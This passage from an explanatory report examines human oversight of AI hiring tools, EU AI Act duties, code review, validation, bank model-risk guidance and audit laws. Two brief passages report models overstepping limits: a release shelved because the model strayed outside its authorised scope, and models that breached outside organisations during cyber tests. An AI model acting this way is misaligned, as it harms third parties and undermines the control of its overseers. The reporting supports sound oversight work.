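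A label can also contain a judgement that looks like a technical description. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers. One had worked on a request to track garment workers' movements on video, which the client called "object tracking". She watched the footage, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record a rest as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Had the project gone ahead, a manager who saw only "inactive" on a dashboard would have had little reason to question it.

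### Where to put the cut-off

The HR manager chose to show the recruiter 30 CVs, but the vendor's engineers had already decided that the system would use a single cutoff, shortlisting CVs above it and automatically rejecting those below. They could have added a middle band of CVs for the recruiter to read.

Suppose the top 30 applicants scored 80 or more and still go straight to the shortlist. The table shows the effect of lowering the cut-off for automatic rejection, with invented figures for how many of the rejected applicants a careful reader would have found suitable.

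| Tool rejects everyone below | Rejected unread | Suitable people among them | Borderline CVs for the recruiter | Reading time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 570 | 63 | 0 | None |
| 70 | 510 | 39 | 60 | 3 hours |
| 60 | 400 | 17 | 170 | 8.5 hours |
| 50 | 250 | 5 | 320 | 16 hours |

The freight planner, ranked 41st, would have scored in the 70s, so the recruiter would have seen her CV if the cut-off had been 70. The share of applicants who are suitable falls from two in five among those scoring in the 70s to one in five in the 60s and about one in twelve in the 50s.

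If the recruiter again corrects 40 per cent of wrong decisions and overturns 3 per cent of right ones, she would let through about five suitable people and four unsuitable ones who scored in the 50s. Among those who scored below 50, she would let through two suitable people and seven unsuitable ones. On these figures, the cut-off should be about 50 if both kinds of error matter equally, and higher if 16 hours of reading would make her careless.

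To fill in the column of suitable people, the engineers need someone to read a sample of low-scoring CVs without seeing the scores. Changing the cut-off also doesn't correct a bad score. If the tool took 30 points off for a career gap, an applicant who deserved 75 would get 45, and the tool would reject her at every cut-off in the table.

The engineers also chose to shortlist applicants by rank. A shortlist of 30 excludes 95 per cent of 600 applicants but only half of 60, even if the two groups are equally good. A minimum score avoids this, but a model update that lowered every score by five points would exclude more people even though nobody had changed the minimum.

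### Article 14 as a design brief

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these choices into legal requirements. It lists five things the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provider must build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The examples in the table are for the CV tool.

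| What the overseer must be able to do | A feature that would help | A feature that would only appear to |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot malfunctions | A flag on any CV unlike those in the tests, such as one with a two-year gap, and an alert if scores drift from month to month | The words "AI can make mistakes" under every score |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter grades some CVs before their scores appear, and later sees how often a wrong score changed her mind | A reminder about automation bias that she clicks away each morning |
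| Interpret the output correctly | Next to each score, the share of applicants with that score whom human readers found suitable | A fluent justification that the language model writes after it has set the score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A reopened application joins the shortlist, and the applicant gets a new email | An override that disappears when the tool rescores everyone overnight |
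| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A button that holds all unsent rejections and lists those already sent | A button that stops the scoring while the queued emails still go out |

The article's requirement on automation bias is the easiest to meet in name only, because overseers must "remain aware" of the tendency, and a daily reminder arguably achieves that. Awareness may not change much, since the warning in the Joint Research Centre experiment did not stop the biased adviser from affecting who got the job.

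An override helps the planner only if it comes before the company fills the post, so a two-day delay before rejections go out may matter more than the design of the override button. Reversing a rejection also depends on records. Article 26, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the logs contain only what the engineers chose to record. If they record the score but not the system prompt or the model version, nobody can later rerun the planner's CV under the same conditions.

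The deployer can't make up for most missing features. Article 26 leaves it free to organise its staff, but they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. Even an excellent recruiter at the logistics company could not hold the emails if the vendor had not built a way to do so.

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a station. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 has no comparable requirement for hiring, so a vendor that wanted to save money could choose from the right-hand column every time and wait for an authority to object.

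### Why engineers think it is someone else's job

Engineers are more likely to build the useful features if they regard later oversight as part of their work. Most of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed did not see it that way. They came from universities, open-source projects and companies of all sizes. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought someone else should deal with it, usually at another point in the chain.

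Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into self-contained modules so that each person can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Large projects would be hard to manage otherwise, but the same habit can lead engineers to treat the people affected by a system as one more detail outside their module.

Participants passed responsibility to others wherever they worked in the supply chain. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. Another, who had assembled translation demos from existing components, said his team did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, that any engineer who built on the demos would know about bias, and that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Closer to the users, a technical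 lead at a virtual-reality firm with military customers was glad programme managers worked between him and those customers.

Other reasons were more ordinary. One participant had no work time for responsible AI because nobody above him had asked for it. Another expected to lose track of how clients used his software once he had 10,000 of them. Some teams had contractors write model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits, because engineers saw the cards as paperwork.

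Some of these people were right that they could see little of how their work would be used. The inventor of a general method for tuning models can't know that a vendor will use it to rank freight planners. The translation engineer's case is weaker, since he had chosen the framework and could have tested his own demos for biased output. The interviews had 27 participants, all but one of them men and some recruited through existing contacts, so they show how engineers reason but not how common each view is. They also predate ChatGPT, and firms now build many more products on a few large models.

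The participants did act when something outside their module prompted them, such as a customer, their reputation or a friend's question about their job. One team removed the parts of its software that made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into face recognition (whose face is it?). Anyone determined could still train a recognition system, but it would take more work.

### Attaching duties to modules

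If engineers think in modules, lawmakers and managers could attach duties to the modules. Widder and Nafus consider a version of this in which each team would add what it knows to a model card that travels with the model from firm to firm, and a manager would decide who fills in which part. No engineer would have to foresee everything. However, they worry that the card would leave out harms that come to light through journalists or the people affected. Besides customer checks like those mentioned earlier, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists duties that could apply to the original developer of a model that others modify, such as monitoring the modifications and leaving a safety margin for their possible effects.

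These duties work best if each fault belongs to one module. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) accepts that modularity makes it easier to trace failures and assign liability, but compares AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Different combinations of components can produce the same behaviour in the finished product. The planner's rank of 41 would not by itself show whether the model firm's engineer or the vendor's engineer had failed in a duty to deliver an unbiased part.

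The boundary between two firms' software need not also be the boundary between their responsibilities. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) describes firms that keep control of the evidence, the review and the final sign-off while letting other companies' AI agents send them work and collect the results through a standard interface.

Specific duties, such as recording a known weakness, running a test or keeping the previous version, can therefore work quite well for individual modules. A duty to ensure that the finished product treats people fairly has to fall on someone who can test the whole product, which for the CV tool is the vendor.

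### Who may say no inside a laboratory

A frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most advanced general-purpose models, makes many of these decisions itself. Such companies can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risks, applies to the providers of the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 such providers. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for these risks into four roles.

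| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Manage the risks of the models they build |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Carry out risk assessments, and help and check the risk owners |
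| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit | Tell the board or independent body whether the risk management is adequate |

The owners control what the company builds, so it makes sense for them to manage the risks, but they may also have the most to gain from a release. The person who monitors them must therefore have a different job. None of the four descriptions expressly gives anyone a veto over a release, so the company's own procedures determine whether a worried risk officer can stop one or only object in writing.

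The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies the division into four roles as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. It interprets the text, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. The commitment also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer who can't get time on the company's machines has to rely on the product team's own tests. Another measure calls for a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about risk without retaliation, which matters because the first person to notice a problem may be a junior engineer with none of the four roles.

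In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which has signed the code, had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and the board can reverse the decision. The leaders who would normally block a release are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. The episode suggests that test results can stop a planned launch. The arrangement would face a harder test if the leadership wanted to go ahead and the board or the risk officer had to overrule them.

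At a small firm like the CV vendor, one manager might hold all four roles. An engineer who noticed the problem with career gaps would then have to persuade the manager who had promised customers a delivery date.

### When AI writes the code

Engineers now also have to oversee AI in their own work. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, or accepted into its software, in May 2026. In October 2024, Google said AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

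*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on unusually detailed records of that reading. It studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, which a colleague traditionally reviews before the company merges it. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

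The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Applying the shares that He and colleagues report to every 100 pull requests at the start gives these approximate figures:

| Pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
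| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The share of pull requests without human review roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 per cent, and their number rose ninefold because there was so much more code. Reviews with comments grew almost in line with the number of reviewers, perhaps because each person could manage only so many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. AI reviewers did much of the remaining work, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

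Yet the code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had caught very little. But a bias against career gaps would not show up in these figures either, because the software would run as intended and nobody would have a reason to undo the change.

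This was one company, which was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. AI probably doesn't fully explain their low rate, because it was already low before the analysis could detect any AI-written pull requests.

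Changes by developers who don't know the code well do not always get closer scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people do review AI-written code, it can take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

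An engineer who approves a change without comment is still recorded as its approver. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines how a software project's records tie human responsibility to individual changes. Such records can identify who approved a change, but they don't contain the forum to which that person would have to answer. If the CV vendor's engineer approved 40 AI-written changes in a month and one of them altered how the tool scored career gaps, the record would name the engineer as the responsible human, whether or not the engineer had read that change.

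The vendor can decide which changes an AI reviewer may approve alone. It could let the AI check a new colour scheme, and require a named engineer to read and comment on anything that affects the scores, the cut-off or the rejection emails. Its engineers would then focus their limited attention on the code that determines who gets an interview.

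## How independent validators test a system

Independent validators test a system they did not build to decide whether it is fit for its stated use. Their independence matters because even an engineer who reads every change to the scoring code checks it against the team's own idea of what the tool should do. In the CV case, the validator had the best chance of finding the career-gap fault before the tool reached any applicants, but missed it.

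### From a claimed use to a verdict

A validator starts with a particular version of a system and a claim about what it is for. The claim must be specific enough to test, such as "ranks applicants for planning jobs in logistics" rather than "helps companies find talent." The validator also needs the documentation and some test cases with known right answers, and should set the pass marks before seeing any results. The validator then gives a verdict on that version for that use.

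| Verdict | When it is appropriate | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system meets the pass marks for the claimed use | Customers may use it for the types of job it was tested on |
| Limit | It works for part of the claimed use, or only with a safeguard | A person must read every CV with a gap of more than six months |
| Reject | No limit or safeguard would contain the fault | The vendor has to rebuild the scoring |

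An average error rate can hide a serious fault that affects a small group. Suppose the validator runs the tool on 500 suitable applicants, only 20 of whom have a career gap. The tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of those without a gap and 30 per cent of those with one. That makes 48 + 6 = 54 wrong rejections, or 10.8 per cent, which few people would notice is higher than the 10 per cent expected from a tool with no bias against gaps. Looking at the 20 separately helps only a little, because six wrong rejections out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 15 to 52 per cent.

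The test suggested earlier for the vendor, scoring the same CVs with and without a gap, would be more sensitive because nothing else differs within a pair. It takes little work, though a validator who knows statistics but not recruitment might not think of it.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have some of the most developed rules for this work, because they have long used models to approve loans and value investments. In April 2011, two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers usually call SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The guidance is built around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on those people's incentives, competence and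 influence.

The guidance treats independence as a matter of incentives. Validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes, and their pay should reward critical reviews. But the guidance sees independence as a means to an end and judges it by what validators do. Developers may run some of the tests themselves if an independent person reviews that work critically and adds further checks.

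Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Influence means that validators have the authority to challenge developers and that they report to someone senior enough to make sure problems get fixed. The guidance suggests looking for cases in which validation changed a model or its use. If a bank's validators have approved 40 models in a row without conditions, the board should ask to see the evidence, although all 40 may have been good.

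The guidance also says that users' complaints are no substitute for independent validation, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them and tend to concentrate on whatever affects their own performance figures. For example, an HR manager whose recruiter now reads 30 CVs instead of 600 has little reason to look for faults in the tool.

Validation has three elements: examining whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring the model in use and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. The last includes back-testing. Suppose a model predicts that 3 per cent of 10,000 borrowers, or 300, will default within a year, and 390 do. If borrowers default independently, the number would fall between about 267 and 333 by chance in 95 years out of 100, so the model looks wrong. In a recession, though, many people default at once, and the validator has to work out whether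 the extra defaults came from a flaw in the model or from the recession. For this kind of reason, the guidance warns that back-testing is not a mechanical process.

If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. It should reject a model whose deficiencies are too severe to fix. Banks should review each model at least once a year.

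Validators should also track how often staff override the model and how those overrides turn out. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Tracking outcomes makes the override rate more useful than it is in most organisations, because it shows whether the reviewers were right.

The 2011 guidance drew on the experience of supervisors and banks, not on experiments, so it doesn't show how many faulty models validators catch.

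### What now applies to a bank's AI

On 17 April 2026, the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, which it says requires expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. It drops the annual review and doesn't mention overrides. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use. The text is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

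The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that reads the applicant's letters and drafts a recommendation. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said supervisors planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that in June supervisors were still relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, when they asked banks about AI.

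The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The title refers to AI in general, which the US government now calls "super intelligence", as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The framework covers generative AI and agents, but according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements for banks and isn't meant as a mandatory self-assessment.

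Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners may consider whether the people overseeing an important system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Under the OCC's framework, a single validation may not be enough for a system that can answer the same question differently each time, or whose behaviour changes when a supplier updates the model. A validator of the CV tool would have to run each test CV several times and repeat the tests after every update. If the freight planner scored 74 on one run and 81 on the next, she might make the shortlist only on some nights.

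US banks have plenty of advice on how to validate a language model, but neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires them to have an independent person validate it before they put it into use.

### When the EU requires an outside body

The EU AI Act requires a check, called a conformity assessment, before a high-risk system goes on the market, but the provider usually does it itself. For the CV tool, the vendor checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it designed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

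| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if the standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | An outside body |
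| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those rules, which for riskier devices includes an outside body |

An outside body that assesses systems is called a "notified body" because a member state has notified the Commission that it is competent. The body reviews the documentation and the quality system, can examine the training data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. It refuses the certificate if the system fails. For listed uses, a certificate lasts at most four years before the body has to reassess the system.

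The vendor's self-assessment counts as validation only if people who did not build the tool carry it out, and the Act doesn't require that. A bank following the non-binding US guidance may therefore give a conventional credit model a more independent check than a vendor gives a hiring tool under binding EU law. But an authority can hold the vendor to account for the declaration it has signed.

### Testing the model together with its reviewer

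Testing the model alone doesn't show how good the final decisions will be. It measures the tool's error rate (e), but not how often the reviewer corrects wrong results (c) or overturns right ones (f). Suppose the validator has to choose between two CV tools. Tool A writes a confident paragraph supporting every score. Tool B is less accurate but marks the parts of a CV it couldn't interpret.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
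|---|---|---|
| Decisions the tool gets wrong | 5% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions the recruiter corrects | 10% | 60% |
| Right decisions she overturns | 1% | 1% |
| Decisions still wrong after her review | 5.5% | 4.1% |

A validator who tested only the tools would choose A, although the company would make fewer mistakes with B. The figures are invented, but correction rates varied at least this much between groups of reviewers in the experiments described earlier.

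To measure all three numbers, the validator needs a set of CVs with agreed correct answers and several recruiters like those who will use the tool. Some recruiters judge the CVs unaided, and others judge them with the tool, using the real screen and the time they would have on a normal day. The validator also records the tool's own decisions. If recruiters with the tool do worse than the tool alone, the human oversight meant as a safeguard is introducing errors.

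A good tool makes few errors, so testing whether a recruiter catches them takes a long time. At an error rate of 5 per cent, she would have to read 1,000 CVs to encounter 50 errors, which would take 50 hours at three minutes per CV. Planting errors in one CV out of five would cut this to 250 CVs and 12.5 hours. But a recruiter who sees an error in every fifth CV will probably become more watchful than she is at work, so the test would overstate how many errors she normally catches. The validator could instead spread the planted errors over several weeks of ordinary work, as long as someone removes those CVs before they affect a real applicant.

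The validator also needs to test whether people can stop the system. The validator could ask the HR manager, without warning, to halt the overnight rejections, then time the response and count how many emails still go out. The manager may have the authority to halt the rejections but lack the password needed to do it.

Under the AI Act, the technical documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, but the Act doesn't expressly require a measured correction rate. The vendor's validator can't test the staff of every future customer. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to test a sample of recruiters and attach conditions to the verdict, such as a minimum of three minutes per CV. A customer that allows one minute would then know that the result doesn't apply to its staff.

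### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City has required outside checks on hiring tools since 2023, so there is some evidence of how an audit law works in practice. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Local Law 144 requires employers that use these tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Violators face civil penalties.

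The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool shortlists 6 per cent of women and 8 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, although doing so might break other discrimination laws. Auditors have to compare people by sex, race and ethnicity, so a bias against carers would show up only if it lowered the ratio for women enough to make someone investigate.

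For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool that it covers. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output outweighs the other criteria or can overrule a person's conclusion, and employers largely judge that for themselves. An employer can therefore argue that it needs no audit because its recruiter makes the real decision, even if nobody has checked what the recruiter does.

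The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined how well New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's agency and the comptroller's team reviewed the same 32 companies. The agency found one instance of possible non-compliance and the comptroller's team found 17. No court had confirmed any of these as breaches.

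The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their AI use or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants in those cases often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Neither the students nor the comptroller measured whether hiring had become fairer. Their results suggest that the law rarely resulted in an audit that anyone could read.

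### Illinois, California and the voluntary promises

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it requires annual audits by independent third parties, which similar laws in California and New York do not. The requirement applies to developers of the most advanced models if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must also have suitable experience and get access to all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also has rules on publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

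These are compliance audits. Cooley (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended. Checking this is useful, but a company could follow weak procedures fully and still release a dangerous model. There are no audit results yet because the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

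California's AB 1405, in the version legislators debated in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol in a state registry and let the public report misconduct by them. The registry would bind the auditors on it but would not oblige any company to commission an audit.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would assess models from within the company. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too.

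| Arrangement | Who has to act | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers using covered hiring tools | Yes, since 2023 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers | Yes, with audits from January 2028 |
| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Banks | No |
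| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | No, these are public pledges |

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

The main objection to audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails a client may lose the next contract, and a client who dislikes one auditor's standards can look for a more lenient auditor. New York City bars auditors who helped build or use the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but employers still choose and pay the auditor. Providers in the EU also choose their notified body and pay its fees.

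An experiment outside AI suggests that the concern is justified and that the problem can be reduced. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to commission pollution audits. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had a sample of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

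The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to measure twice than the fairness of a hiring tool. A second auditor could rerun the same test CVs, but only if the vendor had kept that version of the tool and both auditors agreed on what counted as a wrong rejection. Assigning auditors at random also achieves little if only a few firms are qualified and all of them hope for other work from the same developers.

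Most current proposals regulate who may be an auditor but let the company choose which one to hire. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and supervise independent verification organisations that large developers would hire. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. Licensing discourages auditors from being lenient, provided that the government checks some of the audits and withdraws licences for bad work. California's registry would rely more on complaints, but in New York few people knew enough to complain.

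An outside auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared, but an evaluator embedded in the company may notice that a test that failed in March is missing from the June report. Embedded evaluators could come to rely on the company's goodwill, however, so their value will depend largely on who can dismiss them and whether they can publish a critical finding without permission.

A bank's own validators are also paid by the bank whose models they test, and the 2011 guidance tried to protect them through reporting lines, pay and authority. They have the influence to get a model changed, which many outside auditors lack. AI developers can combine the two kinds of check, with an internal team that can delay a release, like the risk roles discussed in the previous section, and an outside auditor the company did not pick. In New York, though, making auditors more independent would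 have helped very few applicants, because most employers published no audit. It is more urgent there to define which tools the law covers without relying on the employer's own judgement, and to give the city a way to find them.

### Who answers for the test itself

Tests can also do harm. Developers and their contractors test whether a model can hack by giving it a target that is supposed to be isolated. In 2026, models entered real companies' systems because tests were misconfigured, in cases that involved Anthropic, Meta, Google and Irregular, a contractor that runs such tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, at least three months earlier (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

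A developer could say that its contractor set up the test, and the contractor could say that the developer's model did something nobody had asked for. The company whose systems the model entered had not agreed to the test and had probably never heard of the contractor. Responsibility may well be shared, since the contractor controls the test environment and the developer supplies the model and decides to have it tested. But the outside company needs one organisation that has to explain what happened, and the developer is the natural choice because it commissioned the test.

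Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), says that a bank using outside help should set out the activities in a clearly written and agreed scope of work. For a hacking test, that document could name who confirms that the target is isolated, who watches the model while it runs and can stop it, and who has to warn anyone affected. The developer would still answer to outsiders, and could then hold its contractor to the agreed tasks. Liability for any damage is a separate question.

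Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The halt reduced the chance of another accident, but while it lasted, fewer outsiders were checking what the company's models could do.

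## How a deploying organisation sets up human review

A validated system still makes mistakes, so the organisation that deploys it has to decide who will look for them. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Eduverse, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The article doesn't specify how much competence or support is necessary. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive an answer from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. Someone can reliably avert a risk only if an action exists that would avert it, and she knows about that action, can carry it out and wants to. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if all four conditions hold. The table applies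 them to the recruiter in the CV case.

| Condition | What the recruiter needs | Closest wording in Article 26 | How it could be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that changes what happens to the applicant | "Authority" | The applications she reopens go to a folder nobody reads |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the tool and her options | "Competence" and "training" | She sees a score of 45 but not the CV |
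| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive, make a choice and follow it through | "Support", read generously | This is her 300th CV of the day |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due | None | Her bonus depends on filling posts quickly |

The last row shows a weakness in Article 26. A company could appoint a competent, trained and authorised recruiter and still reward her for agreeing with the tool.

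Sterz and colleagues also regard the first three conditions as the conditions for moral responsibility, so a company that denies its reviewer one of them can't fairly blame her for what she misses. All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each a particular job requires. Their argument is conceptual, so it helps a company find weak points in its set-up but doesn't predict how many errors fixing them would prevent.

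### Choosing which decisions to review

A company can rarely have someone review every decision, so it has to choose which ones to review. The best candidates are decisions that could seriously harm someone, that the system often gets wrong and that a person has some means of judging better. The company also has to recognise when a decision needs review. Mondaq calls this the trigger, and points out that a control without a reliable trigger works only for the systems an organisation happens to identify. If the HR department starts using a chatbot to summarise references, a policy that requires "review of high-risk AI" has no effect until someone realises that it applies.

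Software can help select cases for human review. Sterz and colleagues describe a tool that would filter out applicants whom the AI had obviously assessed fairly, leaving fewer for the reviewer. They also cite conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance, say 95 per cent. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this made the joint decisions of the person and the system more accurate.

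The method has a drawback for yes/no decisions. A set that contains both "interview" and "reject" always includes the right answer, so the misses, up to about 500 in 10,000 CVs, fall almost entirely among the cases the system decides alone. The 95 per cent is also an average, so the system could do much worse for a small group, such as carers returning to work. The system might have confidently rejected the freight planner. The recruiter should therefore also read a random sample of the CVs that no rule has selected for her.

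Some deployers have to plan their review in writing. Under Article 27, public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. The logistics company is a private employer hiring its own staff, so it doesn't have to do this assessment.

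### The time budget

Suppose the logistics company grows and now receives 10,000 CVs a month. A proper review takes six minutes, which covers reading the CV, comparing it with the requirements of the job and noting a reason. Reviewing every CV would take

10,000 × 6 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours.

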